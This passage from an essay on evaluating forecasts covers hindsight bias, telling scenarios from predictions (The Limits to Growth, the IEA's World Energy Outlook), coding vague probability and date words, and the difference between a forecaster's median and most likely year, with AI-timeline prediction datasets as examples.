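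One defence of a failed forecast is that it was almost right. Experts who in 1988 had expected the Communist Party to keep power in the Soviet Union were especially likely to say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. A near miss counts for something when there is independent evidence of how near it was. The official count of Quebec's 1995 referendum, 50.6% to 49.4% against sovereignty, is good evidence that giving a yes vote a 50% chance was more sensible than giving it 2%. But a forecaster who said that a yes vote was certain was still wrong. Forecasters should also acknowledge when their successes were nearly failures, but Tetlock found that experts seldom did. Those whose forecasts had come true were much less willing than those whose forecasts had failed to agree that things had almost gone the other way.

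In 2025, Hinton used another of the defences, "only the timing was off", for his radiology forecast. This defence is fair if the original text gave a wide range of dates, or presented the direction as the main claim and the year as a guess. Hinton said in 2016 that it might take ten years, which excuses a miss in 2021 but not one at the end of 2026. Without some limit on lateness, the defence can never be refuted, because anything that hasn't happened yet may still happen.

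A forecaster may also say that the condition was not met, which is a full answer if the forecast really was conditional. Showing that it was requires a statement of the condition from before the outcome, in the forecast itself or in something else the forecaster wrote or said at about that time. Whether the condition really failed needs a separate check. If the "if" first appears after the forecast has gone wrong, the forecaster may still be telling the truth about what she had in mind, since people leave out conditions they think too obvious to mention. But she may equally have built the condition from what she has learned since. A critic can't determine which happened from her recollection, and she may not be able to either.

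### Keeping the outcome out

The best protection is a complete record made at the time, including the forecaster's reasons. Roese and Vohs report that people recall an earlier answer better if they thought about it more fully when they gave it. Written reasons also let readers check whether a later defence was part of the original view. Histories written after the event are a poor substitute. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have documented hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, so an article about a crisis may make the crisis look more predictable than it did at the time.

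Someone has to interpret even a perfect record, and that person usually knows what happened. Coding means translating a worded prediction into a standard form (event, date, probability, condition) by written rules. A coder who knows the outcome is in much the same position as the readers Fischhoff told how the Gurkha war ended. The account of the war mentioned that British troops suffered from extremes of heat and cold. Readers who didn't know the ending attached little importance to this, but those told that the Gurkhas had won thought it the most relevant fact. Others were told the same ending and asked to ignore it, and they believed they would have seen the importance of the climate anyway.

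A coder who knows that the iPhone succeeded may in the same way give too much weight to Ballmer's "no chance" and too little to his "2% or 3%". That is an inference from how people read historical accounts rather than a finding about coders, but the risk is easy to avoid. Whoever runs the project first settles the coding rules and removes names, publication dates and anything else that gives away the result. At least two coders then work separately on a mix of forecasts that came true and forecasts that failed. Somebody else looks up the outcomes after the coders hand in their readings.

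It is easier still to do the coding before anybody can know the outcome, as Redwood Research did with Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI.

Blinding may be impossible for a famous forecast, since nearly everyone who could code Ballmer's remark has heard of the iPhone. A coder who knows the outcome can at least consider the opposite by writing down how she would read the same words if the phone had flopped. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians learned the correct diagnosis in a case. Those who also had to give a reason why each rival diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who struggle to think of more may conclude from the difficulty that the alternatives were never plausible.

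The forecaster's recollection is still worth having, if only because she may know of a draft or a recording that nobody else has found. An interviewer should ask for it before showing her the record, because once she has read the record, her account will probably match it and nobody can tell how much she remembered. The interviewer should also ask whether she remembers giving the number or is working out what she must have said, a distinction the 1972 questionnaire did not make.

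Comparing a forecaster's answers with the text helps to show how far to trust her on points that the text leaves open. Suppose a consultant recalls giving an even chance by 2035, but her notes for the talk have 20% by 2040. If she also recalls speaking only about chest X-rays, that deserves little weight unless other evidence from the time, such as a colleague's notes, supports it.

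## Deciding whether a text is a forecast, a conditional or a scenario

Even when a text is complete and correctly dated, it can be unclear whether its author was predicting anything. If the future it describes does not happen, the author may say that it was only a scenario, and critics may call this an excuse. Six questions help to decide who is right. It is best to ask them of each claim separately, since an author can explore a possible future in one chapter and make a flat prediction in the next.

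### Questions to put to a text

A reader can start by looking for a probability or a favoured case. If an author gave a story a 20% chance, it is unfair to say she predicted it. "Most likely" and "our best guess" show which case an author favours, but that case may still be improbable. "Baseline", "reference" and "standard" can mislead, because modellers use these words for the run they compare the others with, whether or not they expect its outcome. "Business as usual", the climate scientist James Hansen's name for one of his 1988 scenarios, has caused similar confusion.

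An author who favours none of her scenarios usually gives them all similar space and detail. If she describes one future over fifty pages and puts two others in an appendix, she probably thinks the first matters more, though perhaps because it is dangerous rather than likely. Scenarios given equal space can still contain a forecast. If a consultant's three scenarios all have machines reading most chest X-rays by 2040, she has in effect forecast that result, unless she adds that the future may fall outside all three.

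A stated condition normally makes a claim conditional, but it matters who controls the condition. If the audience does, the text is often a warning, and the author may hope to make the condition false, as a doctor does when she tells a patient that he will lose a foot if he goes on smoking. If the author controls the condition, she has less of an excuse if the claim proves wrong. A chief executive who says, "If we build the factory, we'll sell a million cars by 2030," knows a good deal about whether she will build it. The hardest conditions to interpret are those that assume the world will carry on as it is. An author who writes "if present trends continue" may think that they won't, but many readers take the phrase as a description of what to expect.

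Authors know that far more people read a title and summary than the chapters. If an author's own summary gives a date without its condition, she was apparently content for most readers to remember the date alone. But newspaper editors write headlines and publishers write blurbs, so a reader should check whether the wording is the author's.

How an author used a result can be better evidence of whether it was a forecast than the name she gave it. If she based a budget on one scenario's figure, or later cited that figure as proof of her accuracy, she was treating it as a forecast. Advice to prepare for an outcome is weaker evidence, because people sensibly prepare for unlikely disasters, for example by buying fire insurance.

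Finally, an author may have corrected misreadings before anyone knew the outcome. If she wrote to tell a newspaper that it had mistaken her scenario for a forecast, the letter is good evidence of what she meant, because she gave up some publicity by sending it. Silence shows little, since nobody can answer every article about a popular book. A late correction, like Minsky's denial in 1997, is weaker evidence, but it may point to words in the original that make the meaning clear.

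### *The Limits to Growth*

Meadows, Meadows and colleagues built a computer model of the world at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials, and described it in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It tracked population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100.

In the model, factories produce goods, some of which are new factories, so industry grows by a percentage each year. Growth uses up resources, and as the best deposits run out, industry has to spend more of its capital on mining and has less to invest. Eventually new investment cannot keep up with wear and tear. Industry shrinks, and farming and medicine, which depend on it, shrink too. Population keeps rising for a while because many young people have yet to have children, then falls.

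That is the "standard run", in which society carries on much as it had for the previous hundred years. In other runs the team changed the assumptions. When they doubled the resources, pollution ended growth instead. When they also added recycling and cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, food ran short. With doubled farm yields as well, industry grew so large that pollution returned. When they assumed perfect birth control instead of higher yields, the food crisis came a decade or two later. With all these changes together, growth still ended before 2100. Only deliberate limits on population and capital prevented a collapse.

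Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They claimed to know that the curves would rise and then fall, but not how high or when. They left the vertical scales off the graphs and said that the exact timing of events was not meaningful. They compared their aim to predicting the path of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can say that it will rise, slow down and fall, but saying how high it will go takes much more information.

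*The Limits to Growth* is far less guarded about the fall itself. The first of three numbered conclusions in its introduction is that, if present growth trends "continue unchanged", the world will reach the limits to growth within a hundred years. "The most probable result" will be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry. Later the book says that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". It also says that the model uses optimistic figures wherever there was doubt, so growth would probably end sooner in the real world than in the model. Near the end, the book drops the condition and states a suspicion that the growth phase cannot last another hundred years.

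The main claim is therefore a conditional forecast, stated confidently. The disclaimer about the graphs doesn't cancel it, because an author can predict that a curve will turn down without predicting its details. Readers were also more likely to see the confident statement, which is in the introduction, than the disclaimer, which comes more than a hundred pages later.

The warning in *The Limits to Growth* was conditional on present growth trends continuing. The world's people and governments could change those trends, and the book urged them to do so. In a commentary at the back of the book, the Club of Rome's executive committee said that the project was not "a piece of futurology" and that its goal was to warn people of crises so that they could prevent them. Early press coverage could sound like prophecy even when it included the condition. *Time*, as quoted by The Patriot Post (2012),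 imagined cold furnaces in Pittsburgh and called the scene "only grim inevitability if society continues its present dedication to growth".

The authors' conduct is mixed evidence. The commentary fits a warning, but Creative Computing (1976) reported that one of them defended the model's numbers by saying that they matched actual trends from 1900 to 1970. That is an argument for trusting the model about the real world, though a weak one, because the team had seen data from those decades when they chose the numbers.

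### The charge that the oil would run out

Critics usually take their examples from a table of resource lifetimes that Meadows and colleagues published separately from the runs. For each of 19 resources, they calculated how long known reserves would last, first if use stayed constant and then if it grew at a rate taken from the US Bureau of Mines. Known reserves are deposits that people have located and can extract at a profit.

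The calculation is short. If the world uses an amount C this year and use grows at a continuous rate r, then after T years it will have used C(e^(rT) − 1)/r. Reserves that would last s years at constant use amount to C × s. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives:

lifetime = ln(r × s + 1) / r

Known oil reserves would have lasted 31 years at constant use. With growth of 3.9% a year, the formula gives ln(2.209)/0.039, or about 20 years. *The Limits to Growth* then repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves, to allow for new discoveries, and got 50 years.

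| Resource | Years at constant use | Assumed growth in use per year | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves | Date that critics give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 | 1981 |
| Tin | 17 | 1.1% | 15 | 61 | 1987 |
| Zinc | 23 | 2.9% | 18 | 50 | 1990 |
| Oil | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 | 1992 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 | 1993 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 4.7% | 22 | 49 | 1993 |

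The dates in the last column are not in the original table. They seem to come from adding the fourth column to 1972, although the gas figure would then give 1994.

Writers have repeated these dates with varying care. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Running Out of Evidence* keeps both assumptions, saying *known reserves* would be gone by those years *at exponential growth rates*. Ronald Bailey (2004), in testimony for a US House committee, also mentioned known supplies, but described the growth rates as ones the authors "expected to occur". Reason's *Bad News Bearers* drops both assumptions and says the study predicted the world would run out of oil by 1992. Bjørn Lomborg says the authors predicted that aluminium, copper, gold, oil and several other resources would run out before 2013.

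Bailey's wording has some basis. The growth rates were official projections, and *The Limits to Growth* did expect rapid growth to continue unless people chose to stop it. But nobody had to believe that known reserves would stay fixed for decades while companies kept exploring, and the book evidently didn't expect that, since it added a column with reserves five times as large. Lomborg's claim depends on ignoring that column. Counting from 1972, 12 of the 19 lifetimes based on known reserves end before 2013, but only gold's does if reserves are five times as large.

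The rest of the book is also hard to reconcile with the charge. Right after discussing the table, the authors said that actual availability would depend on more complicated factors, including prices, mining technology and substitutes. They then ran a more detailed model for one metal, chromium. Known reserves would last 420 years at constant use and 95 with growing use, but the detailed model, which they called more realistic, gave 125. The standard run also began with enough resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use. If use grew at oil's rate, by the formula those resources would last about 61 years, until the early 2030s. The authors are unlikely to have built their main run this way if they expected oil to be gone by 1992.

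Some of the wording in *The Limits to Growth* does support a stronger reading. The book introduces the figures that assume growing use as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continued, and says that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth". The word "actually" makes a calculation sound like a prediction, and a reader who stopped there could understandably remember it as a forecast. The book also claims that most important resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially, however optimistic the assumptions about discoveries and recycling. That is a conditional forecast, but it concerns cost and cannot be checked until the 2070s.

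An encyclopedia article on *The Limits to Growth* faults the book for not clearly denying the predictive reading, apart from a note that matters might be more complicated. The complaint is reasonable for the table but not for the graphs, which the book plainly said were not predictions. Donella Meadows, a co-author, responded to the charge in a newspaper column, quoting a book by Gregg Easterbrook that said *The Limits to Growth* had projected that oil would run out "by the 1990s". She wrote more than twenty years after publication, so the table's fivefold column and the caveat are much better evidence of what the book meant.

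### Comparing the runs with later data

Other writers have defended the model by comparing its runs with what has happened since. The encyclopedia article quotes a later report's claim of "unsettling evidence that society is still following the 'standard run'". If that is right, it counts against the claim that events have already refuted the model, but it is little help in judging whether a collapse is coming.

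The runs differ mainly in how growth ends. The standard run and the run with doubled resources share every assumption except the resources, so population and industry rise for decades in both. Data from those decades can't show which run the world is following. The same data also fit many rival theories, including any in which growth levels off gently at some later date. The team itself claimed validity for each graph only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins.

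Anyone making the comparison also has to decide what to measure. The model has one general resource and one class of long-lived pollution. Carbon dioxide in the air, lead or pesticides could each represent pollution, and the choice can make the match better or worse. A fair comparison would set the measures in advance and test several runs, as well as a simple continuation of past trends, against the same data.

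### The World Energy Outlook

The main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* start from assumptions about policy. The Energy Institute's magazine *New Energy World* describes the Current Policies Scenario as a snapshot of rules already in place, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have proposed but not yet adopted. A third scenario works backwards from the goal of net zero emissions by 2050.

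The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) says that there is "no single storyline about the future of energy" and that none of its scenarios is a forecast. In a commentary on the same edition, the IEA added that neither of the two policy scenarios aims at any particular outcome. These statements are easy to find, while a reader of *The Limits to Growth* has to search for similar ones.

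The best-known complaint about the outlook concerns solar power. Critics have plotted successive editions against actual installations. The policy scenarios repeatedly showed the world adding solar panels at a fairly steady pace, but it added far more year after year. The agency's disclaimer implies the defence that a scenario based on today's policies will come out too low if governments later adopt stronger ones.

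That defence can explain why the misses all went the same way, but it covers only the part of each miss that new policies caused. Suppose a scenario has the world adding 50 gigawatts of solar in a year, and the world adds 100. If new policies account for 20 of the extra 50, the defence doesn't cover the other 30, which come from something else, such as panels getting cheaper faster than the modellers assumed. If the 50 gigawatts was a scenario, the agency didn't predict it, but its model may still have handled solar badly, and repeated misses in one direction are good reason to suspect that it did.

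Critics also argue that the disclaimer makes little difference, because governments and investors use the central case as a forecast anyway. Journalists treat it as one too. New Energy World reported that the agency "predicts" the world will probably overshoot its 1.5°C goal. Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock* says that the IEA "forecasts" how much oil "could" pass through the Strait of Hormuz in 2030. But a reader's mistake is weak evidence of what an author claimed. The evidence is stronger if the author knows about the mistake and encourages it, for example by giving one case most of the attention.

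Opponents of climate policy also treat the scenarios as forecasts, but think they are wrong in the other direction. The Institute for Energy Research, a US advocacy group, criticised the agency for "unrealistic forecasts", including one of peak oil demand before 2030. It blamed the Announced Pledges Scenario, in which governments keep their climate promises. However, a headline in Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an analysis of the 2025 edition, links a fossil-fuel peak before 2030 to stated policies. Errors on solar and oil don't cancel out, and criticism from both sides doesn't show that the agency is right.

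In 2025 the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which it had last published in 2019. According to the Institute for Energy Research, oil demand in this scenario reaches 113 million barrels a day by 2050. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said that governments' policies now diverged substantially and that policymakers needed a framework. Carbon Brief called the result a major shift in emphasis between the scenarios.

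Readers immediately disagreed about which of the two policy scenarios described the likely future. Mark Mills, in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, called the restored scenario a "more realistic baseline". Carbon Brief described it as a world in which governments abandon their planned policies. Both descriptions fit the same assumptions. Choosing between them requires judging whether governments will do what they have said, and the agency declined to make that judgement. Publishing both scenarios together strengthens the claim that neither is a forecast.

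The 2026 edition, published in November, kept both and added a case in which governments respond more strongly to that year's energy crisis. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) gives some of the edition's figures. Electricity supplied 23% of the energy that consumers used in 2025. By 2035 its share reaches 28% under current policies, 29% under stated policies and 35% on the path to net zero. Warming reaches about 2.9°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.5°C under stated policies. On the path to net zero, it peaks at about 1.7°C and then falls below 1.5°C.

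The choice between the two policy scenarios matters a good deal for warming but hardly matters for electricity's share in 2035, so someone who takes either share figure as the agency's expectation is less obviously mistaken. In all three scenarios, warming also exceeds 1.5°C, at least for a time. When all of an agency's scenarios share a result, the agency has come close to forecasting it, so New Energy World's "predicts" was not a bad description of that finding.

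Birol went further when he presented the 2026 edition, saying he could see no "credible pathway" for the energy world to return to the way it was before the crisis. That statement is a forecast, even though it accompanied a set of scenarios.

### Testing the defence

"It was only a scenario" is a strong defence when the disclaimer appeared where an ordinary reader of the number would have seen it, in the summary or beside the graph, and the author acted consistently with it. That means she gave the alternative scenarios real attention, corrected people who quoted any scenario as a prediction, and didn't rely on one as a prediction herself.

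Authors are most tempted to break the last of these rules when a scenario comes true. A consultant who writes a scenario in which machines take over X-ray reading, and later boasts that she saw it coming, has treated the scenario as a forecast. She can't then disown the failed scenarios in the same report. Likewise, a fair critic shouldn't call a text a forecast only when it was wrong.

The defence also applies only to what the disclaimer covers. The IEA can fairly say that it never predicted low solar growth, but it is still responsible for the assumptions in its model. The same limit applies to *The Limits to Growth*, whose passages need to be judged separately.

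| Claim in *The Limits to Growth* | Kind of claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth can't level off before 2000 | Forecast | Correct |
| About 7 billion people by 2000, barring a sharp rise in deaths | Forecast | Too high |
| Known oil reserves last 20 years with use growing 3.9% a year | Projection | Reserves didn't stay fixed, so it says nothing about when oil runs out |
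| Decline in population and industry is the most probable result within a century, if growth trends continue | Conditional forecast | Open until 2072 |
| The curves of the standard run | Projection, offered as a scenario | Can't fail as a forecast of dates or amounts |

The population figure is a better example of a failed forecast than the oil figure. The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, roughly 2.5 billion more than in 1970, whereas the book forecast an increase of about 3.4 billion. Elsewhere, the book gave a figure of 5.8 billion for 2000, but that calculation assumed that families would shrink to replacement size by then. An admirer who quoted that number as a near miss would be leaving out the condition, as critics do with the oil table.

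## Turning loose wording into dates and probabilities

Forecasts often use words like "probably" or "within a generation" instead of numbers. Anyone who wants to compare such a forecast with others, or with what happened, has to choose a probability and a year, and that choice can shift the forecast by decades.

### Probability words

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed to it, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the questioner, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer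 was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

No attack came. The estimate looks like a bad miss if "serious possibility" meant 80% and a sensible precaution if it meant 20%, and each reading has a board member's support. Other documents from the time narrow the range only a little. *NIE-29/1*, a follow-up from May 1951, repeated "serious possibility" but added that developments did not appear to justify concluding that an attack would take place. That is hard to reconcile with 80%, but it fits 20% and 50% about equally well.

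Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that assigned numbers to five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out putting adjectives such as "serious" before it. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted the chart, and one of them complained of bogus precision. Kent gave up hope of printing it in every estimate, so a coder can't assume that later estimates followed it.

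A coder who reads "we believe it likely" should assign a probability only to "likely". Kent points out that writers add "we believe" out of modesty and almost never mean to change the odds. Multiplying 75% for "we believe" by 75% for "likely" would give 56%, which is probably lower than the writer meant.

In February 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that a CIA plan to invade Cuba with an army of exiles had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, collapsed that April. *War and Chance* (Friedman 2019) compares how people understood the phrase. David Gray, the officer who wrote the report, later said he had meant it as a warning, like a C grade, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, recalled reading it that way. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marines, thought the plan should have worked, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs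 had endorsed the plan.

The full sentence supports both readings. In the version that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces, the Chiefs sound encouraging when they give the plan a fair chance "despite the shortcomings pointed out in the assessment", but less so when they describe what it could still contribute if it fell short.

Retellings often put a number on "fair chance". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), the Chiefs had privately agreed on about 30%. But Friedman's source is an interview that Gray gave to the historian Peter Wyden fifteen years later, when he still regretted not having insisted on percentages. Gray may have remembered correctly, but he knew by then that the invasion had failed, and hindsight bias could have lowered his figure. People who see the phrase without knowing this history tend to assign it a higher probability. In a workshop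 poll by the forecasting company Good Judgment, described in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, answers for a "fair chance" ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

People agree much more closely on the meaning of some words than others. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" met this threshold easily, with 90% of analysts within ten points of 75%. "Possibly" fell short at 53%, as did "serious possibility" at 49%. The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" also had two separate peaks.

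In a recent and much larger test, more than 5,000 people assigned numbers to 19 phrases in an online quiz. Kucharski reports on the quiz in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of the answers from Kucharski's public data.

| Phrase | Kent's chart | Commonest answer from Wark's analysts | Median in Kucharski's quiz | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
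|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will (happen) | Not included | 100% | 100% | 91–100% |
| Almost certain(ly) | 87–99% | 90% | 95% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 70% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Serious possibility | No number | 60% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Realistic possibility | No number | Not asked | 60% | 25–80% |
| Might (happen) | No number | 50% | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% | 20% | 5–30% |

Wark's analysts and Kucharski's mostly British and American volunteers gave similar numbers for "likely", "unlikely" and "almost certain", some sixty years apart. A coder can therefore assign those words a probability range with some confidence, even in an old text. A coder can't usefully put a number on "might" or phrases built on "possibility" unless the author was following a published scale. Kucharski notes that the official British definition of "realistic possibility" is 40–50%, which suits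 an official report that uses the definition but not a newspaper column.

These figures also describe how readers understand a word, whereas a coder wants to know what one author meant by it, which can depend on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) remark that it could be irresponsible to call a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche "unlikely", though that is the ordinary word for it. Survey results can also depend on the form of the answer. When Ebert, Miller and colleagues asked users of Scottish avalanche forecasts what "likely" meant, those who answered with a percentage chance gave significantly different numbers from those who answered with a frequency. If an author has used the same word beside a number elsewhere, that number is better evidence of what the author meant than any survey.

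### Date words

Words for time are just as loose. Wark asked his respondents what "next few years" meant. The most common answer was two to five years, but only 34% chose it, while 30% said two to four and 19% said two to three.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. To compare these, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down. If a statement gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median expert's date. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI somewhat below human level or far above it, because the collection had few of either and about the same number of each. That may keep the overall median about right, but it can give the wrong date for when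 a particular person expected human-level AI.

Armstrong had no fixed rule for coding "within thirty years". In a forecast made in 1990, the phrase could mean a range from 1990 to 2020, with a midpoint of 2005, or an end date of 2020. He read extracts from the sources and decided case by case. That is sensible for a single text, but another coder could follow all his written rules and still record a date fifteen years from his.

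Whether a coder records the midpoint or the end date could change the apparent pattern in the data. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert were for AI arriving in 16 to 25 years, which they took as weak evidence that experts favour such dates. "Within forty years" falls into that group if the coder uses the midpoint, and "within twenty years" does if the coder uses the end date. Recoding the ambiguous statements both ways would show how much of the cluster is due to the coding.

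A later analysis of the same collection, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, records up to two years for each statement. The first is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the second is the latest year by which it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. A statement that AI will arrive "in about 2045" gets 2045 for both. A statement that only denies that AI will exist in 2050 gets a blank for the first and 2050 for the second.

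AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing survey summaries, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries from biased searches, and statements that weren't about general AI. It added a few predictions that the collectors had missed, which brought the total from 95 entries to 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030 after the cleaning. Under AI Impacts' own rule, the median was 2037 for the earliest year when a prediction implies AI is more likely than not, and 2033 for the latest year when it implies AI is still less likely than not.

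Cutting the collection by almost a third did not change the median, while changing the rule moved it by three to seven years. The means were less stable. Cleaning raised the mean of Armstrong's dates from 2040 to 2046, and both of AI Impacts' means were 2067 because a few extremely distant dates dominate them.

Some statements give only one of the two years, so the medians, 2033 and 2037, describe partly different sets of people. They therefore can't be read as the two ends of a typical forecaster's uncertainty.

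### Four statements under both rules

The table below applies both rules to four invented statements, modelled on examples that AI Impacts discusses. All four speakers are talking in 2000.

| Statement | Armstrong and Sotala | AI Impacts: more likely than not from | AI Impacts: less likely than not until |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will come in about 100 years" | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 |
| "AI will come within 100 years" | 2050 as a range, 2100 as an end date | 2100 | Blank |
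| "AI will not be here by 2080" | 2080 or left out | Blank | 2080 |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000" | 2500 as a range, 3000 as an end date | 3000 | Blank |

Both rules convert "in about 100 years" to 2100. They treat that as the date when the chance reaches 50%, although the speaker may have meant her most likely year. Neither rule records the range that "about" covers, which could easily be thirty years on each side for a date a century away.

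Armstrong's midpoint puts "within 100 years" fifty years earlier than "in about 100 years". AI Impacts points out that people who use these phrases probably don't disagree by that much, but its own date of 2100 can be just as far from what the speaker believes. "Within 100 years" sets a limit, and the speaker's 50% date depends on how sure she is that AI will arrive by then. If she is speaking in 2000 and thinks the chance of AI arriving is the same each year until it does, 90% confidence in the limit means a chance of about 2.3% a year. The cumulative chance then passes 50% after about 30 years, in 2030. If she is only 60% sure, it passes 50% after about 76 years, in 2076. Her wording is consistent with both dates, so a coder can only guess at her median.

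Armstrong's published rules don't mention denials such as "not by 2080". He only ever used a date from the text or the midpoint of a range, so he would have to enter the statement as 2080 or leave it out. Entering it as 2080 would record a sceptic as expecting AI that year, when she may think it will never come. AI Impacts' rule avoids this error by leaving out people who say only when AI won't arrive. The median of 2037 therefore omits some of the most sceptical people, which biases it early. It also includes people whose "within" or "before" gave a date later than their real 50% point, which biases it late, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

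The speaker who says "obviously before 3000" plainly expects AI long before then, but both rules drop "obviously", the most informative word in the sentence. A single entry of 3000 hardly affects a median, but it would raise the mean by about 15 years if the other 64 entries averaged 2050.

Sometimes the year in a recorded prediction comes from the interviewer. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who thinks AI will more likely than not exist by 2020. An interviewer asks her whether it will exist in 2060, she says yes, and her prediction enters the data as 2060.

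Even when a survey asks for explicit probabilities, the answers can depend on how the question is framed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined a 2023 survey of AI researchers about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The organisers asked half the respondents for the date by which this would be 50% likely, and the median answer was 20 years away. They asked the other half how likely it would be by certain dates, and the median answer was 30% for 20 years away and 50% for 40 years away. A coder should therefore record the question along with the answer.

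### A protocol

Coders have to write their rules before they convert any statements. In the post that released his data, Armstrong advised anyone recoding it to choose their criteria in advance and work from a copy without his dates. The rules should cover how to treat "by", "within", "about" and "not before", and which probability words get a probability range and which don't. It helps to test the rules on a dozen statements, revise the rules, and then leave those statements out of the results.

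Two people should then code every statement separately, without knowing how the forecasts turned out. Before they discuss their entries, someone should record how often they differed and by how many years, and these figures should be published with the results. If two coders typically differ by eight years on the same sentence, a five-year difference between two groups of forecasts means very little. After the discussion, they can agree on an entry or keep both readings.

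A language model can serve as one of the coders, but at least one coder should be a person. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 probability phrases and found that the models assigned the phrases higher probabilities than people do, so two models could agree closely and still share the same error.

If the wording allows a range, the entry should keep it. For example, if a consultant said in 2012, "Machines will probably read most chest X-rays within thirty years," a fair entry would be "60–80% by the end of 2042; median not stated", with the band for "probably" taken from Wark's survey. Anyone who needs one figure for a whole collection can calculate it twice, once with the earliest reading of every ambiguous statement and once with the latest. A conclusion that holds both times doesn't depend on how those statements were coded. Adamczewski similarly advises against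 reducing a survey result to a single year. He would instead report that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

The coded data should be public, along with the original quotations, because other people will find mistakes in the coding. Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. AI Impacts later noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for how each prediction was reached, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, the same numbers Armstrong and Sotala had given for experts and non-experts.

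They had apparently misread the column, and both accept this. The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons as well as outsiders who relied on experts, so Ray Kurzweil and several other forecasters appeared on both sides of the comparison. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who reported Minsky's disputed forecast, counted as an expert.

Armstrong compared the groups again, using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters. He found that 54% of the predictions by researchers working on general AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. He warned that the data were very sparse.

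## Telling a median from a most likely year

When a forecast gives only a year, that year may be the author's most likely year or her median. The two were about four years apart in the life table, so anyone who compares one with the other may wrongly conclude that the author changed her mind.

### A worked example

Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster thinks an event has an even chance of happening within five years. It can't happen before today but could take decades, so her probabilities have a long tail of late dates. A common way to describe such beliefs is a lognormal distribution, which assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm sets the spread. If it is 0.8, she thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the wait will be between 2.2 and 11.1 years.

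If m is the median wait and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then:

wait at the peak of the curve = m × e^(−s²)

mean wait = m × e^(s²/2)

Her curve peaks after 5 × e^(−0.64), or 2.6 years, which is August 2027. Her mean wait is 6.9 years, which puts the mean date in late 2031. The most likely calendar year is 2027, but its probability is only about 14%, compared with 13% for 2028. The chance of the event by the end of 2027 is about 26%, so she can truthfully call 2027 her most likely year and still think the event probably won't have happened by the end of that year.

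Now suppose that new evidence moves her median to the start of 2032, with the same starting point and the same spread.

| | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2027 (14%) | 2028 (10%) | 1 year |
| Median | Start of 2030 | Start of 2032 | 2 years |
| Mean | Late 2031 | August 2034 | Nearly 3 years |
| Chance by the end of 2027 | 26% | 14% | |

A reporter who compares the forecaster's old peak, in August 2027, with her new median will report a delay of more than four years, but more than half of that gap is the difference between her old peak and her old median.

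A median also moves later while the event hasn't happened, because each passing year rules out some early dates. If this forecaster learned nothing else, her original median would move about six weeks later in the first year and reach the middle of 2031 by the start of 2028. A small shift in an old forecast therefore doesn't always mean that the forecaster changed her view.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* believed at publication

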